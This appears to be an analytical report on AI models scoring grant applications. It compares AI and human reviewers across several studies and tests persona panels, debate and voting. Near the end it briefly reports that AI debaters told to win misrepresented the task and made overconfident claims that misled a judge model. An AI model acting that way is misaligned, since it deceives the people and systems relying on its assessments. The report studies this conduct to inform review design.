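Unanimous agreement among models is less reliable than it seems, because models can share the same mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. A funder that skips the human check whenever every model votes to reject would miss the applications that all the models wrongly reject.

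Research papers are closer to grant applications than any of these tasks except perhaps résumés. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 conference papers. As a panel, the models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is respectable for a funder that often has only two or three reviewers per application, although it took eight models. Between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified appeared in none of the eight AI reviews. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

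### How many good applications a cut removes

A simple model can translate a rank correlation into the share of good applications that a funder will lose. Suppose human scores and AI scores both follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*. After standardising, the AI score *A* of an application with human score *H* is:

*A* = *rH* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

Here *E* is random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI rejects the application if *A* falls below a threshold *t*, which is 0 for a 50% cut and -0.84 for a 20% cut. The chance of rejection is therefore:

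Φ[(*t* − *rH*) / √(1 − *r*²)]

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. Take a correlation of 0.25 and a 50% cut. An application that people would place exactly at the edge of the top tenth has *H* = 1.28 and a 37% chance of rejection. Even one at the edge of the top hundredth, with *H* = 2.33, has a 27% chance.

Averaging over all the applications in the top tenth gives the expected rate of false rejections. The last column gives the same rate for the top fifth, which is close to the share of applications UKRI now funds.

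| Correlation with human scores | Top tenth lost, 50% cut | Top tenth lost, 20% cut | Top fifth lost, 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 9% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2% | less than 0.1% | 5% |

The row for 0.25 is closest to the correlation Thelwall and colleagues found for their best model on UKRI applications. In a call with 100 applications, a 50% cut at that correlation would remove about three of the ten that people would have rated highest. This is an average, and any number from one to six would be unsurprising in a single call.

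A lottery is a useful baseline because it costs almost nothing to run. At a correlation of 0.25, an AI cut of 20% avoids about half of the losses that a lottery would cause, and a cut of 50% avoids about a third. The 50% cut saves more reading, but it also removes applications near the middle of the ranking, where weak AI scores are worst at separating good applications from average ones.

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* proposes using the same kind of AI ranking to find papers that are probably near the borderline, and giving those papers additional human reviews. If the AI makes a mistake, a paper misses an extra review instead of being rejected.

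Extra models hardly change these figures if their errors correlate as strongly as the measurements suggest. For *k* models that each correlate at *r* with the human scores, the correlation of their standardised mean is:

*r* / √[*r*² + (1 − *r*²) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*]

A 50% cut based on one model with a correlation of 0.25 loses 33% of the top tenth. Combining three such models with *c* at 0.6 raises the correlation to 0.29 and reduces the loss to 30%. An unlimited number would raise the correlation to 0.32, and the cut would still lose 28%. If the models' errors were unrelated, three would raise the correlation to 0.41 and reduce the loss to 22%.

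### What the figures assume

The most important assumption is that human scores are the standard. If an applicant's three reviewers were unlucky choices, a different score from the AI may have been more accurate, but it would still appear in the table as an error.

We can make a rough allowance for this. In the UKRI data, the scores of two reviewers of the same application correlate at about 0.24. The average score of a very large group of reviewers would be a much better standard. If the reviewers' errors were independent, one reviewer's score would correlate with that standard at about 0.49, and the average of three at about 0.70. An AI score that correlates at 0.25 with the average of three reviewers would therefore correlate with the better standard at about 0.25 / 0.70, or 0.36.

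| Basis for a 50% cut | Correlation with a very large group of reviewers | Top tenth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 50% |
| AI score | 0.36 | 25% |
| One reviewer | 0.49 | 17% |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 | 5% |

By this measure the AI does better than the earlier table suggests, but it still loses about five times as many of the best applications as three reviewers would. Its losses are much closer to those of a single reviewer. The comparison favours human reviewers in one way, because reviewers from the same field may share errors, as models do.

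The normal distribution is also a simplification. Real scores cluster and tie, and a single correlation may hide differences in the AI's accuracy along the scale. An AI might be good at spotting hopeless applications but poor at ranking competent ones, in which case a 20% cut would do less harm than the table suggests and a 50% cut might do more. The calculation also assumes a fixed correlation, although it could fall if applicants learned to write for the model.

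Finally, the table counts false rejections as if they happened at random. A lottery rejects more good applications, but an applicant who loses one draw has the same chance as everyone else in the next. A model may reject the same kind of application every time, and its false rejections may fall more heavily on one group of applicants.

Using different models at different funders would only partly solve this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down. But a good researcher whose applications happen to score badly with LLMs could likewise be rejected by one funder after another.

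## AI scores compared with past human scores

The safest way to test an AI reviewer is to have it score old applications and compare its scores with the ones people gave at the time. But human scores are an unreliable standard, because experts often disagree about the same application.

### How far human reviewers agree

*Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 applications to the ESRC from 2013 to 2018. The scores of two reviewers of the same application correlated at about 0.2. Differences between applications accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers of the same application accounted for the other 83%.

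Applicants could nominate some of their own reviewers, and 59% of these gave the top mark, compared with 17% of the independent reviewers. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.07. But leaving out the nominated reviewers did not raise the overall correlation above about 0.2.

Reviewers disagree so much that one of them can decide whether an application is funded. Among applications with four reviews, the ESRC funded 56% of those with four strong scores (5 or 6), but only 22% of those with three strong scores and one weak one (3 or lower). Some applications in the second group were presumably worse, so Jerrim and de Vries compared applications that each had two strong scores from independent reviewers. Of these, 54% won funding when the third review was a strong one from a nominated reviewer, compared with 27% when it was a weak one from another independent reviewer. Nominated reviewers rarely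 give weak scores, so much of that gap probably comes from who happened to write the third review.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found even less agreement. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some at the first attempt and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can't tell a good application from an excellent one may still recognise a bad one, which is mostly what triage requires.

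There is some evidence that reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, set a hypothetical funding threshold and checked whether two reviewers put an application on the same side of it. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this difference arose because the "unfundable" part of the scale was about three times as wide as the "fundable" part, so two reviewers could give quite different low scores and still agree that an application should fail.

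The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers four Norwegian funders and 134,991 reviews. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the usual three to five reviews raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good.

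An AI could in principle reduce this noise by applying one scale to every application. Hamilton (2018) reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that Pier's team found reviewers were consistent with themselves but turned weaknesses into scores in very different ways. In the Norwegian data, though, correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was about particular applications, so a consistent scale would not remove much of it.

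Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), however, report in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* that reviewers of these EU fellowships agreed closely. They suggest that this may partly reflect the high quality of the applications. But reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on the ranking. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability for a single review. Its applications' scores were so close together that even small differences changed the order.

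### The UKRI test

Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models on their 2,267 UKRI applications and compared the results with reviewer scores and panel prescores. The models were Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, where "B" means billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Because these two ran slowly on UKRI's secure system, the researchers gave them only the longer instructions and ran them five times per application instead of ten.

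UKRI supplied only the vision and approach sections of the applications, which set out what a project would achieve and how, so the models had less to read than the reviewers. The models also had to judge data management, the team's ability, ethics and costs without the sections on these. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative.

Gemma 3 27B did best. Its scores, averaged over ten runs, had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score across the four calls. Thelwall and colleagues had chosen it as their main model before the experiment, so this figure is inflated little, if at all, by picking the best model after seeing the results. The two reasoning models did consistently worse, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure of the difference. The smallest Gemma model did much worse.

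The AI's scores correlated more strongly with the reviewers' average score than the reviewers' scores did with one another (0.24). But an average is easier to match than a single reviewer's score, because some of the individual errors cancel out. When Thelwall and colleagues compared the AI with one reviewer at a time, the correlation fell to 0.19. The table gives the corresponding figures for each call, along with those for panel members.

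| Call | Applications | Two reviewers | AI and one reviewer | Two panel members | AI and one panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

*Rank correlations. The AI is Gemma 3 27B with ten runs.*

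Thelwall and colleagues also report how often the AI put pairs of applications in the same order as the reviewers. It did so for 57% to 61% of pairs, based on a Kendall's tau of 0.15 to 0.22 between the AI scores and the average reviewer scores. They used a version of tau that allows for ties, which are common when an application has only a few whole-number scores. The percentages would be slightly higher if tied pairs were left out.

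### Why the panel figures look worse

The AI's scores matched the panel's less closely. They correlated at 0.17 with the average prescore and at 0.14 with individual panel members' scores, while the members' scores correlated with one another at 0.38. Taken at face value, these figures would make the AI a far worse judge than a panel member.

But panel members, unlike the AI, had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments. Two people who read the same three reviews will tend to agree even if neither adds much, so their agreement can be misleading. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among individual NIH reviewers rose from 0.08 to 0.67 within their panels after discussion, but agreement between different panels was -0.05. Members of the same panel had converged, but on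 different scores from other panels. UKRI's prescores come before the panel meets, so discussion can't explain their agreement, but shared reviews could have a similar effect.

Shortlisting also lowers correlations, because it removes the weak applications, which are the easiest to tell apart from the rest. If UKRI had shortlisted the top half of applications by average reviewer score, and the scores were normally distributed, this alone would have lowered the AI's correlation with the reviewers' own scores from 0.26 across all applications to about 0.16 on the shortlist, which is almost exactly its correlation with the panel.

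So the AI may be no worse at predicting panel scores than reviewer scores. Panel members agreed with one another much better than with the AI, and the shortlist can't explain that difference, since the AI and the panel members scored the same applications. It is probably partly because panel members saw the same reviews. Each member also read several applications, which may help them use the scale in the same way.

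A model can add little once the weak applications have been removed, as the first ESRC call shows. The AI's correlations with two of the three sets of panel members were 0.003 and 0.020. The prescores in that call had a standard deviation of only 0.46, less than half that of either EPSRC call, so there was little difference in scores to predict.

The reviewer figures are more useful for triage, because triage happens before anyone has drawn up a shortlist. The panel figures matter more for a large cut like CRANE's.

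### Correcting for noise in the human scores

Some of the gap between the correlation of 0.26 and a perfect 1 comes from inconsistency among the reviewers. With the earlier rough correction for this, the AI's estimated correlation with a very large group of reviewers was 0.36. The full calculation gives a slightly higher figure.

Assume that each reviewer's score is the application's merit, meaning the average score that a very large group would give, plus an independent error. The correlation between two reviewers, 0.242 before rounding, is then the share of variation in a single score that comes from merit. For the average of *k* reviewers, that share is:

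reliability = *k* × 0.242 / [1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.242]

With three reviewers this gives 0.726 / 1.484, or 0.49. The correlation between their average and merit is the square root of that, 0.70. This is also the highest correlation that even a perfect AI could expect with the average of three reviewers. Dividing the AI's observed correlation by this ceiling gives its correlation with merit:

0.263 / 0.70 = 0.38

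The earlier figure of 0.36 came from a rounded correlation of 0.25.

Assuming three reviewers is reasonable because ESRC's *Peer review process* gives that number as typical, and in Jerrim and de Vries's data 43% of applications had three reviews and 33% had four. With two reviewers, the AI's estimated correlation with merit would be 0.42, and with four it would be 0.35. A second calculation doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. Single reviewers' scores correlate with merit at √0.242, or 0.49, and dividing the AI's correlation with single reviewers (0.186) by 0.49 again gives 0.38.

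The AI seems to have done about equally well in engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and in social science (ESRC). The raw correlations are slightly higher for the EPSRC calls because their reviewers were more consistent. After each call is corrected separately, the correlations are 0.40 and 0.36 for the two EPSRC calls and 0.39 and 0.37 for the two ESRC calls.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI scores in addition to human reviewers. Under the assumptions above, the average of two reviewers' scores correlates with merit at 0.62. Adding the AI as a third reviewer, with its scores put on the same scale as theirs, raises this to 0.66, and adding a third person instead raises it to 0.70. So the AI provides about half the benefit of another human reviewer at very little cost.

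Thelwall and colleagues also accept that AI might occasionally decide alone, for example on emergency funding or very small grants, and CRANE could cite this in its defence. But the correlation was 0.38 for the AI and 0.49 for one reviewer, so an applicant would still have been better off with a single human reader.

The correction can overstate the AI's accuracy because it assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors. If the AI and the reviewers both overrate polished writing or fashionable topics, this shared bias will make their scores agree, and the formula will count that agreement as accuracy. The correction also defines merit as what reviewers collectively think, and a large group of experts can still be wrong about which research will succeed.

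### Swedish fellowships from 1994

Before the UKRI study, the only published test on applications to a national funder used much older applications. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 postdoctoral fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council, which are public under Swedish law and had been the basis of a well-known 1997 study of gender bias. Expert panels had scored the research question, the method and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the printed pages, translated the Swedish ones into English with Gemma 3 27B and checked the results by hand. They removed personal information and stated repeatedly in the instructions to the models that the year was 1994, so that old ideas would not get lower scores for being out of date.

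Each of six open-weight models scored every application five times from its title and summary, and five times from the full text. The correlations with the panels' overall scores were:

| Model | Title and summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
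| Llama 4 Scout | 0.21 | too few valid scores |

Four models did worse with the full text and none did better. The differences are not statistically significant, because with 142 applications, a measured correlation of 0.33 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.47. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither version is clearly better.

Reading the research plan should help a reviewer who understands it to judge the application. If a model scores just as well without the plan, it is probably responding to the topic and the general type of method, not checking whether the plan would work. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". Scoring of this kind would be hard to defend to a rejected applicant, who may have spent weeks on details that made no difference to the score. There are less troubling explanations, such as scanning errors in the longer texts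 or the difficulty that medium-sized models have with long documents, and a stronger model might overcome both.

The human scores in Sweden were more consistent than those in Britain. For the 26 applications scored by two panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, about twice the best model's correlation with them. One reason may be that the reviewers belonged to a small research community and knew things about the applicants that were not in the text. The models could not use that knowledge, though it is debatable whether a funder would want them to.

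The study also gives a rough idea of how far models share errors on grant applications. On average, the models correlated at 0.34 with one another and at 0.22 with the panels. If we treat the panels' scores as correct, the correlation between two models' errors is:

(0.34 − 0.22²) / (1 − 0.22²) = 0.31

This is less than half the roughly 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found for résumés, so combining models should help more here than it does with résumés. Based on the same two averages, the average score from six models should correlate with the panels' scores at about 0.33. Sandström and Thelwall got their best results by averaging, which reached 56% of the correlation between panels, or about 0.35, barely better than Gemma 3 27B alone on titles and summaries.

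### Proposals for time at a neutron source

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement between AI and human rankings. It used past proposals to the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, where researchers compete for time on scientific instruments. For three instruments and 20 rounds of applications, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in a round, and the study used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. The correlation with the human ranking was typically about 0.6, and ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds.

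Some of this spread is expected because a round for one of the instruments usually had only 30 to 50 proposals. Even if the true correlation were always 0.6, most rounds of 40 would have measured correlations between about 0.35 and 0.77 by chance. The typical figure is therefore more informative than the best or worst round.

But that figure is probably somewhat too high, because Ding and colleagues broke ties in the human ranking by AI score and ties in the AI ranking by human score, which makes the two rankings more alike. They also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 in every round once they exclude the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differ most. Excluding those proposals is bound to raise the correlation, and a funder couldn't do it in practice, because it would need the human scores to find them.

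The task was also easier than UKRI's in some respects. Each proposal was only two pages long, so the model could read the whole case, and all the proposals in a round were for the same instrument. The model only had to compare scientific merit, on the assumption that staff had already checked whether the experiments were feasible. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also be a better judge than Gemma 3 27B, and comparing pairs may work better than scoring. The study changed all of these at once, so its results don't show which mattered.

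Ding and colleagues tested the rankings against publications rather than reviewers' opinions. They checked whether higher-ranked accepted proposals led to more publications, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For one instrument, the AI ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. For another, they scored 0.54 and 0.51. The researchers conclude that the AI was no worse than people at finding productive proposals. But a random order would score about 0.5, so neither ranking was useful for predicting publications. Rejected proposals had no chance to produce publications, so the test can't show whether either ranking identifies proposals that would fail.

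AI comparisons are much cheaper than human reviews. Ding and colleagues put a human review at about $55 and an AI comparison at less than half a cent. At those prices, comparing all 2,415 pairs of 70 proposals would cost about $11, while one human review of each proposal would cost about $3,800 in reviewers' time.

*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several AI agents that correctly identified 87% of accepted proposals for telescope time. This figure can't be compared with a correlation, because a system that approved every proposal would score 100%. To judge whether the system would work for triage, we would also need to know how many rejected proposals it approved.

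### The gap between tested and current models

All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Thelwall and colleagues chose medium-sized models that a funder could afford to run itself, and asked UKRI to install Gemma 3 27B in November 2025. Their results show what a cautious funder could have done at the time. A funder with a newer model might do considerably better.

A model could plausibly reach a correlation high enough to change the conclusion. On the UKRI data, an additional human reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others. A model that reached 0.34 would be as good as one reviewer, and one that reached 0.49 would be as good as all three combined. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.26 with most of the application missing.

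AI scores may move closer to reviewers' scores as models improve. Within the Gemma family, the largest model was much better than the smallest, and a model that can follow a long technical argument should get more out of the full text than the Swedish tests suggest. But the reasoning models in the UKRI test did no better than Gemma, and even a better model won't fully match reviewers' scores if reviewers rely on knowledge that isn't in the application.

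No published study appears to have compared scores from the leading models of late 2026 with human scores on real applications. The closest is *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 among its judges. But the judges scored AI-written proposals on ten research topics, to test the system that wrote them. Liu and colleagues worked from topics rather than real proposals because submitted proposals are confidential in most countries and no public collection exists.

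Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle to better evidence, because UKRI requires offline models, which rules out the leading commercial ones. Ding and colleagues used a commercial model through a provider that agreed not to keep the data. UKRI could also rerun the test under its existing rules with newer open-weight models, using the same 2,267 applications and preferably including the sections that were missing.

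More results should follow. The UKRI study came out of a joint project by Sheffield, the Open University and Salford, which promised to give funders a blueprint by October 2026 for using AI in grant review, according to The Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. Sheffield's similarly named AI Peer project covers journals and the national assessment of university research, not grants (UKRI, *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects*, 2025). According to The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience*, a follow-up called GRAIT will simulate ways of using AI in grant review, including AI-assisted shortlisting, and measure their effects on rankings and reviewers' workload. With both funded and unfunded applications, such a simulation could show how many applications that later won funding a cut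 at 20% or 50% would have removed.

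## Experiments with planted flaws, persona panels and debate

When an AI and past reviewers score an application differently, the scores can't show which of them is right. Thelwall and colleagues concede that nobody can know how good reviewers and panels are at picking the best proposals. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a real application, planting one flaw in it and having an AI review the altered copy. They then know that the copy deserves a lower score than the original, and why, without having to know what score the original deserved.

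### Damaging six applications on purpose

Thorne and colleagues took six EPSRC applications from one university's computer science department. Two had won funding, one had failed and three were awaiting a decision. They devised 42 kinds of damage and had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, review the results in three ways:

- In one pass, the model reads the whole application with UKRI's guidelines and the call document, then gives a score from 1 to 6 with reasons.
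- Section by section, it separately reviews the vision and approach, the team, the costs and the ethics.
- In the persona panel, it plays five reviewers with different concerns, and a chair merges their reviews.

Three other models then compared each review with the exact change and voted on whether the review had criticised the change or an obvious consequence of it. Two of the three agreed with a human checker in all 50 test cases.

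| Kind of flaw | Example | One pass | Section by section | Persona panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Cloud computing costs £120,000 instead of £2,400 | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | The project runs past the call's time limit | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency | A key member of the team disappears | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Alignment | The call now asks for something else | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Clarity | The methods become vague | 1% | 15% | 3% |
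| Impact | Irrelevant organisations replace the main beneficiaries | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| All flaws | | 16% | 29% | 16% |

*Share of planted flaws found. A partial mention counts as half.*

The section-by-section design was best at detecting every kind of flaw. Thorne and colleagues think this is because models reason less well about long texts, and a one-pass prompt often ran to more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). But this design was also the most critical, with nearly half of its comments negative, compared with 22% of the persona panel's. A reviewer that makes more criticisms will hit more planted flaws by chance.

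The section-by-section design also gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other two designs, though this gap doesn't show how far a planted flaw lowered an application's score. Triage needs scores that separate better versions from worse ones, and here the section-by-section design had a clearer advantage. About 50% of the variation in its scores came from differences between versions, compared with 14% for one pass and 11% for the persona panel. The rest was noise from one run to the next. When the model scored the same version repeatedly with the one-pass design, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.4 for the real differences between versions.

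By the formula used earlier for human reviewers, a funder would need to average about six one-pass scores, or eight from the persona panel, to match the reliability of a single section-by-section score. The eight panel scores would use about 36 times as many tokens as that single score.

### What the model missed

The alignment results are less impressive than they look, because Thorne and colleagues changed the call document, not the application. They suspect the model had seen many similar calls in training and noticed that this one was odd. It might not be as good at noticing an application that doesn't fit a normal call.

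Detection was worst for clarity flaws. No design detected deleted explanations of acronyms, probably because the model could work out what the acronyms meant. Some clarity flaws hardly matter, and few human reviewers would complain about a missing linking phrase such as "in light of these findings". But the category also includes missing explanations of an application's methods, which are a serious weakness.

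Thorne and colleagues did not ask people to find the planted flaws, so we can't tell whether human reviewers would do better than 29%. GPT-OSS-20B is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The comparison between designs is probably more durable than the detection rates, although six applications from one department are a small sample for either. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the persona panel, because the researchers stopped its most intensive run after six hours, when it was a quarter complete.

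In triage, missing a flaw does less harm than wrongly rejecting a good application. If an AI misses a flaw, the weak application goes through to human reviewers, who spend some time on it and mark it down. An AI wrongly rejects a good application when it invents a weakness or exaggerates a small one, and experiments with planted flaws can't measure these errors.

### What experienced reviewers thought of the comments

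The second part of the study is more relevant to this question. Thorne and colleagues broke the human and AI reviews of two applications into individual points, and members of EPSRC's pool of reviewers rated 500 of these points. The raters considered most of the AI's points valid. The AI and the human reviewers mostly raised different issues, and only about 2% of points contradicted each other.

The AI focused more on compliance than the human reviewers did, raising specific concerns about data protection, data governance and environmental sustainability. The human reviewers usually just said that the applicants had dealt with ethics adequately. An applicant might find the AI's comments useful, but they are poor grounds for rejection if experienced reviewers consider them too minor for a panel to discuss.

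The raters also agreed with the AI's praise more than with its criticism. The correlation between how positive a point was and how much they agreed with it was 0.73 for the persona panel, 0.61 for the section-by-section design and 0.43 for one pass, compared with 0.26 for human reviews. This is bad for triage, because a funder rejects applications based on the criticism. However, the raters saw only one section of an application at a time, so they may have dismissed some criticisms that would have made sense in the context of the whole application.

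### Inside the persona panel

Thorne and colleagues' persona panel works in three stages:

1. Five personas each read the whole application and write a full review with a score from 1 to 6. The cost analyst looks hardest at value for money, the ethics assessor at responsible research, the "tech evangelist" at ambition, the methodological sceptic at rigour and the impact champion at practical use.
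2. Each persona receives a summary of the application and the reviews, labelled only by letter. It comments on their strengths and weaknesses and ranks them from best to worst.
3. A chair reads the reviews and the rankings, then writes the final score and explanation.

The personas rank one another's reviews with only a summary of the application to check them against. The chair's instructions don't include the application at all. If only the sceptic spots a gap in the methods, the other personas may not be able to confirm it from the summary, and the chair may treat it as an outlier. The chair's instructions mention valid minority concerns, but the chair has no way to check them against the application. This could be one reason five extra reviews found no more flaws than a single pass.

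Another likely reason is that one model plays every role. The members of a human panel have read different things and worked on different problems, while the personas all have the same training. If the model hasn't learned that a method fails in practice, the sceptic persona hasn't either. A panel of different models would vary more, though the measurements of correlated errors showed that models from different companies also share many errors.

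Changing the persona may not change the verdict much. Laddha and colleagues gave models six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, and asked them to mark answers as right or wrong. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08 percentage points between personas. A weaker model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was about 10 points less accurate than usual when told to be lenient. Personas may matter more for grant applications, where the cost analyst and the tech evangelist can reasonably disagree.

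### How a debate works

The persona panel isn't a debate, because nobody revises a review after reading the others. In a debate they do. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which for a grant application would go like this:

1. Each model scores the application and gives reasons, without seeing the other models' answers.
2. Each model reads the others' scores and reasons, or a summary of them.
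3. Each model writes a new assessment and keeps or changes its score.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or reach a fixed number of rounds.
5. A rule turns the last answers into one result.

A majority vote usually decides the outcome when the answers are categories such as "fund" and "reject". For numerical scores, the models' final scores can be averaged, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025).

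Some debates give the models different roles. In a design from *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), one model makes a judgement, a critic model that is encouraged to disagree argues with it, and the first model then makes the final decision.

### Debate against voting

Laddha and colleagues tested debates on the same marking task. Three small models judged whether an answer to a maths, science or reasoning problem was right, using the correct answer as a reference. They debated until they agreed, and if they still disagreed after five rounds, the majority decided. In all seven setups that ran with the full token allowance, the debate was 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points less accurate than its strongest member working alone, while the best majority vote gained the 0.06 points mentioned earlier.

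The debate and voting results aren't directly comparable, because the voting panels came from the five best models and the debates mostly used weaker ones. Comparing a debate with its strongest member also sets a high standard. In the setup where the debate scored 3.29 points below its strongest member, the three models scored 87.8%, 86.0% and 76.9% alone, an average of 83.6%, and the debate scored 84.5%. A funder that didn't know which model was best would have done slightly better on average with the debate than by picking one of the three at random.

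Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate directly with majority voting. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven standard tests. The researchers took a majority vote on the first answers, then let the copies debate and took another vote.

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
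| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

*Average accuracy on seven tests, when every copy sees every other copy's answers.*

Voting did better than debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the advantage came entirely from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic test.

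### Why talking doesn't make the models more accurate

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of conformity. Suppose an AI gives weight *a* to the right answer and *b* to the wrong one, so that its chance of answering correctly is *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). It reads *n* answers from its peers, each of which is also right with probability *p*, and adds 1 to the weight of whichever answer each peer gave. On average *np* of those answers are right, so its expected chance of being right in the next round is:

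(*a* + *np*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*) = *p*

The two sides are equal because *a* = *p*(*a* + *b*). Some debates move towards the right answer and others move away from it, but the average stays the same. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Voting, by contrast, benefits from independent views. If five models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first debate until they all agree, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but they are now right or wrong together, so a vote is no more accurate than a single model.

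This theory's weak point is that it treats arguments as votes. A debate should improve accuracy if correct arguments persuade better than incorrect ones, but Laddha and colleagues found that this often doesn't happen. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, a copy with the right answer abandoned it in response to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases.

Debate can't correct a mistake that every model makes, because no model gives a different answer. In Laddha and colleagues' procedure, no debate takes place in that case. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found strong agreement among leading models acting as judges, but this agreement came partly from shared model families and did not reliably match the official results.

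### When debate helps

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the instructions matter. They asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in another AI's work, a task closer to reviewing than answering exam questions is. A judge, another copy of one of the two models, read the debate and decided.

When each debater tried to win, the results were poor. The debaters misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them. When they tried to reach consensus instead, they dropped useful objections, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weak one.

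A third set of instructions worked better. Each debater had to add evidence the other had missed, accept the other's correct points and support its claims with exact quotations, which a program checked. If the two models agreed at the start, there was no debate. With this method, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which were about equally good, scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher together than the better of the two did alone. The score is out of 100 and gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. The debate also beat voting at the same cost. Pairing a model with a much weaker partner gave mixed results, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with such a partner than alone.

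A funder could apply the quotation rule to grant applications. A model that flagged a budget as inflated would have to quote the figure, which would make it harder to convince the judge of an invented weakness. The rule is less useful for omissions, because a model can't quote missing text, and many of the flaws planted by Thorne and colleagues were deletions.

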